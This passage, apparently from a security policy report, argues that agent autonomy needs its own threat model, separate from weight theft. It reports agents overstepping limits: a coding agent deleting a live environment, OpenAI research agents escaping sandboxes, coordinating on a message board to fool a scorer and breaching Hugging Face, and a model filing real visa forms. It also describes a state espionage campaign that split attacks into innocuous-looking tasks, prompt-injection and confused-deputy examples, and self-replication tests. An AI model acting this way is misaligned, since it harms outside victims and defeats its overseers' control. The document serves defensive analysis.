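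In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December, after it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called it a user error, not an AI error. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer gave the agent more authority than the job needed and the agent then chose a destructive way to do it.

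Nobody had asked these agents to hack anything or disabled safeguards for a test. They resemble the invoicing company's agent far more closely than the agents at Hugging Face do. They also did much less damage, mostly to the organisations using them, while the agents under test broke into strangers' systems. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate. People also delete live databases by mistake, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often a human does it in the same number of hours of work.

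The evidence therefore shows that deployed agents do cause damage without being instructed to, but it is too thin to show how often. Such damage may be more common than the public record suggests, because a company that loses its own data has little reason to announce it. The early signs at OpenAI also suggest that the problem is not just a by-product of hacking tests, since the agents that first tried to get past their restrictions in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file.

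### What happened to the weights

None of these accounts reports that a developer lost control of its model's weights. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the company's first three incidents, and that the tests ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems.

OpenAI may have come closer to losing its model weights. Its list of what the agents took contains passwords, private data and source code but no weights. On 19 July, however, agents gained access to authentication tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps secrets for its cloud systems. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down almost all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began to replace the encryption keys. OpenAI doesn't say that the agents tried to reach the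 weights, and the posts on the message board were mostly about how to fool a scorer. Hugging Face still lost control of part of its systems to models that never left OpenAI's possession.

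## When an attacker directs the agent

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Spies and criminals can deliberately use the same kind of agent to break into computers in two ways. They can operate an agent through an account with its developer and direct it at a target, or they can take over an agent that already works for the victim by planting instructions in something it will read. An adversary directs the agent in both cases, so neither is a control incident as the US agencies define it.

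### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

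The group had built its own software around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the software split the attack into small technical jobs for many instances of Claude. Each job looked ordinary on its own, and the operators claimed to be testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use.

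People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from mapping a network to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and decide what data to take. They were approvers on the five-level scale of user roles described earlier.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human direction. It inferred this from the pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The report's two worked examples are easier to interpret. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator accounted for about 3 to 5% of the total time in both.

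Claude also made mistakes. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the 80 to 90%

Outside experts quickly questioned the report. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, wondered why Claude would give attackers nearly everything they wanted when ordinary users got obstruction and hallucinations.

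CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the traces that other organisations can search for in their own systems. He also said that existing tools already detect the techniques Anthropic described. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated.

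Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the operation looked like a hybrid, with people supervising the critical decisions, and that conventional scripts could have been similarly efficient. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found the choice of model odd because a Chinese state group could have used a private model instead of one whose American developer watches for misuse. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen.

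The critics are right that outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure. It also leaves out the work of building the software, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the system. But Klein claimed less than the headlines did, telling CyberScoop that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten and that it still needed a human operator. If that is roughly right, the AI saved the attackers a lot of labour, even if it did a much smaller share of the work autonomously than Anthropic estimated.

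Later evidence also supports this account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected sign-in tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like.

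CISA has now provided confirmation from outside the company. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), covers ready-made software that uses agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, though MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that the agency gave no number. Some of these frameworks are free to download, so a newcomer can skip much of the building work that Klein described. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic likewise found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate agents, not in technical skill.

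### Accounts were enough

GTG-1002 used Claude through accounts, as a paying customer would, so even perfect protection of the model's weights would not have prevented the campaign. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's API keys, the credentials that let the victim's software send requests to an AI model, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

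Anthropic had a chance to intervene because the attacker used accounts that the company could ban. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

A developer sees only the requests sent to its own models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers already spread the steps of an attack across models from several companies, so any one developer may see too little to recognise it. They cite a breach of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude.

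### What an operator could delegate by 2026

GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's work at each stage. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate how much of that supervision a later model could do without. In these tests, a model works without human help on simulated networks called cyber ranges, including the 32-step corporate network that AISI also used to compare open-weight models.

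AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete takeover of the corporate network. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control systems, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in three of ten.

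On shorter hacking tasks, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the tests could hardly measure the two models' abilities, partly because only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

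An attacker with many targets can tolerate four failures in ten, so they might let such a model work through a network and read its report afterwards. But the test ranges have no active defenders, the model starts with access to the network, and it isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real network, a failed attempt can alert defenders, who would then stop the next one. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, which many small organisations have. AISI also says its tests can't show whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

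### The confused deputy

The second kind of attacker uses an agent that the victim already runs. Computer security has an old name for the underlying problem, the confused deputy, which is a program that legitimately holds some authority and is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't. In the standard example, a compiler is allowed to write to a company's billing file because it records what each user owes. Users aren't allowed to change that file, but a user can tell the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The system allows this because it checks only whether the compiler may write to the file, not on whose behalf it is writing.

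An agent can also become a confused deputy, usually through prompt injection. Suppose the programmer at the invoicing company asks her coding agent to fix the discount error. The agent opens the documentation of a software library that the invoices depend on. A prankster has added an instruction there for any AI assistant that reads the page to end its report with the word "pineapple". The harness adds the page to the same running text as the programmer's request. The agent fixes the error and ends its report with "pineapple".

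The prankster has no account at the company and has not broken into anything. A harmful sentence would reach the model the same way, and its effect would depend on what the agent is allowed to do and whether anyone reviews its actions.

| What the agent can do | If the programmer reviews each action | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Read one repository and write a report | She sees an odd sentence in the report | She may act on a false report |
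| Change code in the repository | She can reject a change that has nothing to do with discounts | The change stays in the code until someone finds it |
| Publish new versions and read the live database | She has to spot one bad request among many routine ones | Customers may receive altered software, or their records may leak |

The compiler is easier to fix than the agent because its designers can make it open output files with the user's permissions instead of its own. An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a legitimate request in a repository's documentation that contributors run the tests before submitting a change. To distinguish such a request from the prankster's sentence, the model must judge who wrote the text and what the programmer would want, and it does this imperfectly.

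Zhang and colleagues place prompt injection and confused deputy attacks at different stages. Injection corrupts an agent's reasoning, and the confused deputy appears once the agent has tools. The distinction is useful because an agent can act on an injected instruction, whereas a chatbot would only write a bad reply. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planted instruction may lead the agent to change a file or save a note in its memory. The agent later reads the note as its own, so the instruction can influence a task unrelated to the page where it was planted.

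### How often injection works

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks work, but no single success rate describes them. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security published from 2022 to 2026, and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and released code or data. The studies measure success so differently that their results are hard to compare. Most of the evidence concerns single agents. Researchers have given less attention to attacks that persist over time, exploit the relationship between agent and user, or spread through groups of agents, although long-running agents are probably the most exposed to them.

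The evidence on defences is weaker still. Few of the studies test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it, and a filter that stops every attack on a fixed list may fail against one written by someone who has studied the filter. Repeated attempts can also defeat a good defence. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure would do better. A low attack success rate in a published test is therefore encouraging but doesn't justify giving an agent access to a live database.

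Attackers have also hijacked agents outside the laboratory. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention the "s1ngularity" attack of September 2025, in which attackers used their targets' own agents to manage the theft of data. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, among the methods of opportunistic criminals. Neither source estimates how common such attacks are. Counts of control incidents don't show their frequency either, because they leave out prompt injection, an omission that TechRadar criticises.

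### What autonomy adds to an attack

The most obvious gain for an attacker who operates an agent is saved labour. If each four-hour stretch of an attack needs ten minutes of a person's attention, as in the slower version of Anthropic's first example, one operator could in theory keep 24 attacks going at once. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. He argues that agents make it practical to study a small company's forgotten web pages and old code, so being obscure no longer protects it.

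Older automated attacks also repeated the same steps everywhere, so one software update could stop them all. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect a single update to be less effective against agents that adapt to each target.

People also have fewer chances to notice an attack. Ten hired hackers would know roughly what they were doing, and any of them might refuse, boast or confess, whereas each instance of Claude was given one plausible job. Victims have less time to notice, because stages that once took days can follow one another within minutes. MeriTalk reports that the security company Elastic found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells defensive software, but CISA agrees that speed and scale are what has changed.

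A hijacked agent saves the attacker even more work, since the victim pays for the computing and supplies the credentials. One sentence planted in the documentation of a popular library could reach thousands of companies' agents. The user who approves the agent's actions is the person most likely to notice, but many experienced users of coding agents have turned that approval off. Afterwards, the company's logs may show only its own agent using its own account.

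### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same agents, and there is good evidence that they benefit. In 2025 the maintainers of open-source software struggled with a flood of false, AI-written bug reports. By 2026, according to a footnote in Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the widely used data-transfer program curl was receiving more reports of confirmed vulnerabilities than before AI, although AI-written reports kept coming. An AI tool from the company XBOW topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data. The curl result suggests that models now invent fewer findings, which helps attackers too.

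Defenders have some advantages too. They can examine their own code and test their systems every night without hiding, and developers can give them better models first. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes Project Glasswing, the invitation-only programme through which Anthropic offers Mythos 5 for defensive security work. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report used a model of that class, though the report covers only the attackers Anthropic caught.

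For now, the attackers' agents are fast but noisy. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects them to access honeypots by mistake. These are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Because the frameworks rely on familiar techniques and known flaws, CISA mostly recommends familiar defences, such as prompt software updates, stronger sign-in checks and separated networks.

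Defenders may not always have the advantage of noisy attackers. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it evaded them. Normally an attacker has to spend time and money to get around a new detection. Here much of that burden shifted back to the defenders, who had to produce another detection.

Mistakes also tend to do more harm when defenders make them. If an attacker's agent invents a password, the login fails and the agent tries something else. If a hospital's defensive agent mistakes a busy records system for an intruder and shuts it down, patients suffer. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep a person in charge of drastic steps, which slows their response. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour.

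Agents probably help organisations that can repair flaws and act on alerts quickly, and leave the others worse off than before. The invoicing company could have an agent search its code for flaws every night, but it would gain little if nobody installed the fixes for a month. CISA also recommends deciding in advance who may disconnect which systems, and practising the procedure. This would cost the company almost nothing and can shorten the hour that Roth describes.

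## The argument that autonomy is a separate concern

Hugging Face lost control of servers to models that never left OpenAI, and the spies of GTG-1002 needed nothing more than accounts. Cases like these suggest that guarding the weights is not enough. The argument that autonomy is a security concern in its own right has four premises:

1. Serious harm can come from an agent whose weights never leave its developer.
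2. Measures that prevent copying do not by themselves limit what an authorised running copy does.
3. More autonomy raises the harm one deployment can do before anyone intervenes, even if the number of holders stays the same.
4. The people able to respond differ, and so do the remedies open to them.

If these claims hold, autonomy needs its own threat model (a description of what could go wrong, what would cause it and who could stop it) and safeguards to match.

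Several institutions already make roughly this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as distinct from other AI security, and believes agents bring a class of problems that existing frameworks were not designed for. In its slides on incident response, NIST proposed a similar split between incidents in which AI is attacked and those in which it carries out the attack.

The conclusion leaves open which concern is greater. A house needs both a smoke alarm and a door lock, whether fire or burglary is more likely, because neither can replace the other. Even if proliferation were by far the larger danger, all four premises could still be true.

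### Harm from a model that stayed where it was

One real case is enough to establish the first premise, and there are several besides Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* reports that an OpenAI agent breached the database of Australia's health system in June 2026 because the portal didn't provide information it needed for its task. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September that its models might have affected them.

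Some cases involve no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

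The visa forms did no serious harm. The breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia were serious, since strangers' software got into private systems, but neither comes close to the catastrophes that people fear from the spread of dangerous models. The evidence therefore establishes the premise only for harm on the scale of these breaches, and extending it to anything larger is extrapolation.

Many security professionals would dispute that the agents caused the harm. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio argues that the vulnerability is the test environment, not the model, when safety depends entirely on that environment staying secure. Aviv Nahum of Above Security calls the incidents "preventable security mistakes". In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs an identity-verification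 company, describes the OpenAI case as "purely governance and operational failure". Bernard Montel of Tenable complains in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* that the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat for poor engineering.

This objection fits some cases much better than others. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to test environments that somebody had misconfigured and left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents worked around the restrictions meant to contain them. OpenAI's staff did make ordinary mistakes, such as letting the test continue after an alert. But the agents reached the internet through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, which is hard to call a misconfiguration.

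Even where the misconfiguration was real, it was only part of the cause. A chatbot without tools could not have used the connection that Anthropic left open. Among the agents that did use it, one model stopped after identifying its target as a real company, while another carried on. Meta's model had internet access because of a mistake by Irregular, the firm that also built Anthropic's tests. It then exploited a weakness in a third party's service and changed a company's internal systems, although no setting required it to.

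Some practitioners add that none of this is new. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents went out of bounds. In one, a misconfigured firewall let an agent start scanning systems beyond the tester's network. In another, a basic hacking exercise at the startup Armadin, an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because the flag it was looking for might be on the system behind it. One practitioner told Axios that the frontier labs' "fear-mongering" was making people in the field roll their eyes.

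This history supports the premise more than it weakens it. If agents at unrelated companies keep finding the gaps people leave, designers should plan for agents that look for gaps. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise operators to build their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

The critics are right about responsibility, and right that much of the repair is ordinary security work. Montel is also right that a developer that leaves a connection open should not make the model a scapegoat. But the critics are wrong to call the problem "purely" one of security. OpenAI itself concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and a company that fixed only its firewall would still be running the same agents.

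### What a lock on the weights leaves untouched

The second premise is nearly true by definition. Encryption and access rules keep the weights from people who shouldn't have them, but an authorised copy has to be decrypted before it can run, and these measures do not control what it outputs once it is running.

RAND's limit on how fast data can leave a server hinders model theft but would not stop an agent from sending harmful commands. At ten kilobytes per second, stealing a large model would take years because its weights take up so much data. A command to delete a database needs fewer than 100 characters, so the same connection could carry 100 such commands every second.

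The one exception is the isolated network in the draft standard for SL5, which protects the weights and would also have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But it wouldn't have stopped them from taking over OpenAI's own package store, and it wouldn't suit most customers, who want an agent because it can reach their email, code and databases. So the premise is true of most weight protection and only partly true of the strictest kind.

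Experts who write about agents also tend to treat autonomy and proliferation separately in practice. Of the ten technical controls that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, only one mentions copies of the weights. The rest concern access, instructions, network limits, testing and ways to stop an agent. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) presents a threat model for an open-source agent that assumes the weights are trustworthy and excludes attacks on them. The threat model still includes planted instructions, malicious plug-ins, corrupted memory and leaked data.

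OpenAI's response in July also had to cover both the model's weights and the jobs already running, because locking the weights prevents people from starting new copies but doesn't end a job that has already loaded the model. OpenAI locked down the research model's weights and shut down the jobs that used them, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the model and its derivatives.

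### Each concern without the other

Suppose a developer keeps its model's weights in hardware from which nobody can copy them. A hospital group rents an agent built on the model and gives it administrator rights over patient records. On Friday evening, a manager asks the agent to clear up duplicate files and goes home. The agent merges files that share a name and date of birth and deletes the originals, but some of the merged files belonged to different people. By Monday, several hundred patients' records list someone else's allergies, and a nurse is about to rely on one of them.

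No attacker was involved, nobody stole or leaked anything, and the model had only one holder throughout. Meeting SL5 in full would not have made the patients any safer. Apart from the perfect hardware, this is similar to what happened with the coding agents at Replit and Amazon.

In another hypothetical case, a criminal group steals the weights of an equally good model and runs it on a computer with no tools and no network connection. The members ask it how a water company's control system works and where its weak points are, then carry out every step of the attack themselves. The model has no authority over anything and almost no autonomy, because it only answers questions.

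The group may still poison a city's water. It can train the safeguards out of its copy, and no provider will see its questions. By contrast, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could ban and report them because the model ran on a system it oversees. The developer's sandboxes, approval buttons and narrow permissions wouldn't help against the group, because it isn't running the stolen copy in the developer's harness.

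Both stories are simplified. In practice, thieves who had a capable model would probably connect it to tools within days. But the stories show that each danger can exist without the other, though not how often this happens. That possibility is the core of the claim that the two dangers are separate.

### What autonomy adds when the number of holders is fixed

Suppose an agent takes one action a minute, and one action in 1,000 starts damage that continues until a person notices. In an eight-hour run, the chance of damage is about 38%. If someone watches each action, the damage lasts perhaps a minute. If someone instead reads the log at the end of the run, it lasts a little over four hours on average. Both cases involve the same model, with the same error rate and permissions, held by only one organisation.

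Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, explain why the delay matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A filter can withhold harmful text before anyone reads it, but it can't reverse an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Errors also compound, because each action changes the environment in which the agent chooses the next one. They describe the loss of human control as a risk that grows as people give agents more autonomy.

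The Hugging Face case provides some evidence. OpenAI varied how much reasoning text its agents could produce during the test, and found that agents able to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. Nobody was checking these agents' steps, so more working time meant more unsupervised decisions. Qasim Mithani of the security company depthfirst told The Straits Times that OpenAI's monitoring systems weren't active during the incident, and that they could have flagged the agents' behaviour more than a day before the breach if they had been.

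This is decent evidence about long unsupervised runs, but it doesn't test the effect of supervision. A proper test would give the same model the same tools and tasks, and change only how often a person has to approve an action. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) has a similar gap. It ranks risk as rising from traditional AI through chatbots to agents, but agents differ from chatbots in their tools and access as well as their autonomy, so the ranking can't show which of these differences raises the risk.

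The premise also depends on authority. An agent that works for a week in a sealed environment can't hurt anyone outside it, however autonomous it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* emphasizes this point, and the Frontier Model Forum agrees that potential damage scales directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. Authority does limit the possible damage, but autonomy determines how much of it can happen before a person can object, so a security team has to know both. An agent can also raise that limit during a run, as OpenAI's agents did when they collected other people's credentials.

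### Whether capability is the real cause

A more basic challenge to the third premise is that capability drives the risk and autonomy is a distraction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special expertise in AI, comes close to this view. It doubts that agents act of their own volition and stresses that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. The example of criminals with a stolen question-answering model shows that the point about damage is correct.

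But the premise is only that more autonomy means more harm from a given deployment, so some harm can still occur without autonomy. The premise also doesn't depend on agents having volition, since the hospital's agent needed no desires to merge the wrong files.

Capability does matter. A weaker model wouldn't have found unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store, and NIST, NSA and CISA attribute what is new about these incidents mainly to the combination of the systems' agentic nature and their hacking ability. The visa applications are a counterexample, because submitting a web form takes very little skill, and the mistake became 20 applications because nobody had to approve them.

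There is also evidence that the same model can be far more or less dangerous depending on its surroundings. OpenAI found a hundredfold drop in attacks when the same model ran with the company's product harness and instructions. This counts against the claim that capability explains everything, but it doesn't prove that autonomy explains the rest, because the drop didn't come from human approval.

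Li and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They ran 12 models through four safety tests and found almost no agreement among the resulting rankings (0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical). If capability alone determined how dangerous an agent is, the rankings should have been more alike. But the tests cover different dangers, and 12 models is a small sample.

The objection is still a reason to account for capability in threat models, but not a reason to merge the two concerns. A more capable model is more dangerous both if someone steals it and if its owner leaves it unattended.

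### Whether deployers can just grant less

If autonomy is a design decision, a deployer can choose less of it. Montel argues roughly this when he asks for strict permissions and network sandboxes instead of debates about moral alignment. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told The Straits Times that an agent needs technically enforced limits on which systems it may access, what it may do after a refusal, and when it must stop and ask. Someone making this objection accepts the first three premises but disputes that the conclusion follows, because a danger that one setting can remove hardly needs its own threat model.

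This is good advice for many companies, and the invoicing company should take it. An agent that may only propose changes to one repository doesn't need an elaborate analysis. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope can make it less usable, and that permissions that expire after each task don't suit recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day. It also says that approvals may create an illusion of oversight if users just click through them. A deployer can therefore add formal limits to an agent's autonomy that barely reduce it in practice.

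The objection also assumes that whoever chooses how much autonomy an agent has bears the consequences. Hugging Face and Australia's health system had no control over how OpenAI ran its agents. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* faults OpenAI for removing the models' safeguards without relying more heavily on other controls, but Hugging Face bore the consequences of that choice. An outside party needs a threat model that includes other people's agents, because it can't reduce those agents' autonomy.

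### Who can respond, and how

The developer and its security staff, perhaps with help from an intelligence agency, can protect the weights before a theft, but they can do very little after a theft or an open release. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that governments can still use export controls at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints.

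More people can act against a running agent than can guard a frontier model's weights. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down six computing jobs that its agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts they had made, and disabled 311 repositories they were using for messages. Hugging Face, the victim, had replaced two of the stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had taken them. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, makers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents visit, and users. Most of these have no part in guarding the weights.

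Autonomy and proliferation also have different warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. A team watching only for copies of the weights would not have seen these signs.

| | Proliferation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Asset at risk | The weights, and later whatever a new holder attacks | Anything the agent's accounts and connections can reach, including strangers' systems |
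| Source of harm | People who obtain the model and misuse it | The agent's own actions, whether from error, a badly set goal or planted instructions |
| Warning signs | Large transfers out of storage, or unusual access to the weights | Credentials used outside the task, unexpected connections, messages between agents |
| Who can stop it | The developer before the copying; afterwards nobody can reach every copy | The operator at once, if someone notices; victims and tool providers in part |
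| Reversibility | The developer can't recall copies | The operator can stop the agent and restore some data, but can't undo a leak |
| Main defence | Few people and systems with access to the weights | Narrow authority, supervision and a tested way to stop the agent |

Remedies against agents depend on someone telling the victim, and disclosure is still poor. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August and reported it to the authorities on 10 September. TechRadar argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train and test agents. In the days before the agencies published it, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer, and put a defence official in charge of designing a way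 for them to do so.

The fourth premise is true but less clear-cut than the others. At a frontier developer, the same security team may guard the weights and monitor the agents, using many of the same tools. Official guidance also discourages too sharp a separation. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. TechInformed explains that the guidance treats each agent as an identity with its own keys and permissions. This fits agents into zero-trust architecture, an existing approach that checks who is making each request and what they are allowed to do, and avoids a separate layer of controls for AI.

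Separate safeguards for autonomy need not involve new technology or a new department. But somebody has to go through the agent's permissions and work out what would happen if it misused all of them over a weekend, which a review of who can download the weights would not cover.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

Some people accept all of this but still think proliferation is worse. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has claimed that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. OpenAI could end its research model's activity in a few days, but nobody could do that with a model thousands of people have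 downloaded.

The objection is about which concern is greater. It does not challenge any of the four premises, and its point that the remedies differ supports the fourth.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* calls it misguided to think that open models are inherently dangerous. Microsoft and Nvidia are more moderate in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They argue that a system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as its openness, but concede that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. Both companies have an interest in this debate, as does Anthropic, which sells closed models. Open models also helped Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, which used them to investigate after the safeguards on Claude models mistook its work for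 hacking.

If two models are equally capable, a copy that can't be recalled is probably the worse long-term problem, because its owner can keep misusing it for years, even after the misuse is discovered. But the models are rarely equal, because the most capable ones are usually closed, and their developers run them as agents months before anyone else has a comparable model. An off-switch also helps only after someone has noticed a problem. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, when the private data was already gone.

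The advantage of the off-switch would disappear if an agent could copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and keep running there. Sourbut (2026) calls this full escape in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, and considers it hypothetical but perhaps close. Agents have, however, already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems.

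## Where the two concerns meet

An operator can stop an agent because the operator controls the computers that run the model. If the agent copies its model to somebody else's computers, the operator loses that control, and a failure to contain the agent has also caused proliferation. When a person downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent without limits, no provider ever controlled the computers it runs on. In both cases it is hard to say whether the problem is autonomy or proliferation.

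### What an agent needs to copy itself

To copy itself completely, an agent has to move its weights, its harness and its instructions. The harness and instructions are small files, but the weights are large and need powerful chips to run. The agent has to pay for a computer with those chips or break into one, and the copy then has to keep running while people try to remove it.

Two sets of tests cover parts of this process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for separate, simplified steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents broke into a server and installed a working model there in one continuous run.

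| What the agent needs | What these tests cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Simplified tasks, and copying weights the agent could already read | Removing a frontier model from guarded storage |
| Computing power | Renting from simulated providers, and breaking into prepared servers | Finding weakly protected servers with suitable chips on the internet |
| Money and an identity | Simplified tasks, including identity checks | Earning enough to pay the bills for months |
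| A working copy | Starting an open-weight model on a new machine | Doing the same with a frontier model's own weights |
| Persistence | Simplified tasks on keeping access to a computer | Surviving while owners, providers and police try to remove it |

### The institute's results

The institute's tests come from a set called RepliBench. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the set's 20 tests. By summer 2025 two frontier models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access.

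The UK AI Security Institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could retry a failed step, but each failure might alert someone. The institute therefore uses RepliBench mainly to rule out replication, because a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, though one that passes them all might still fail at the whole job.

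These results are also old for this field. They cover models released up to October 2025, before any of the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

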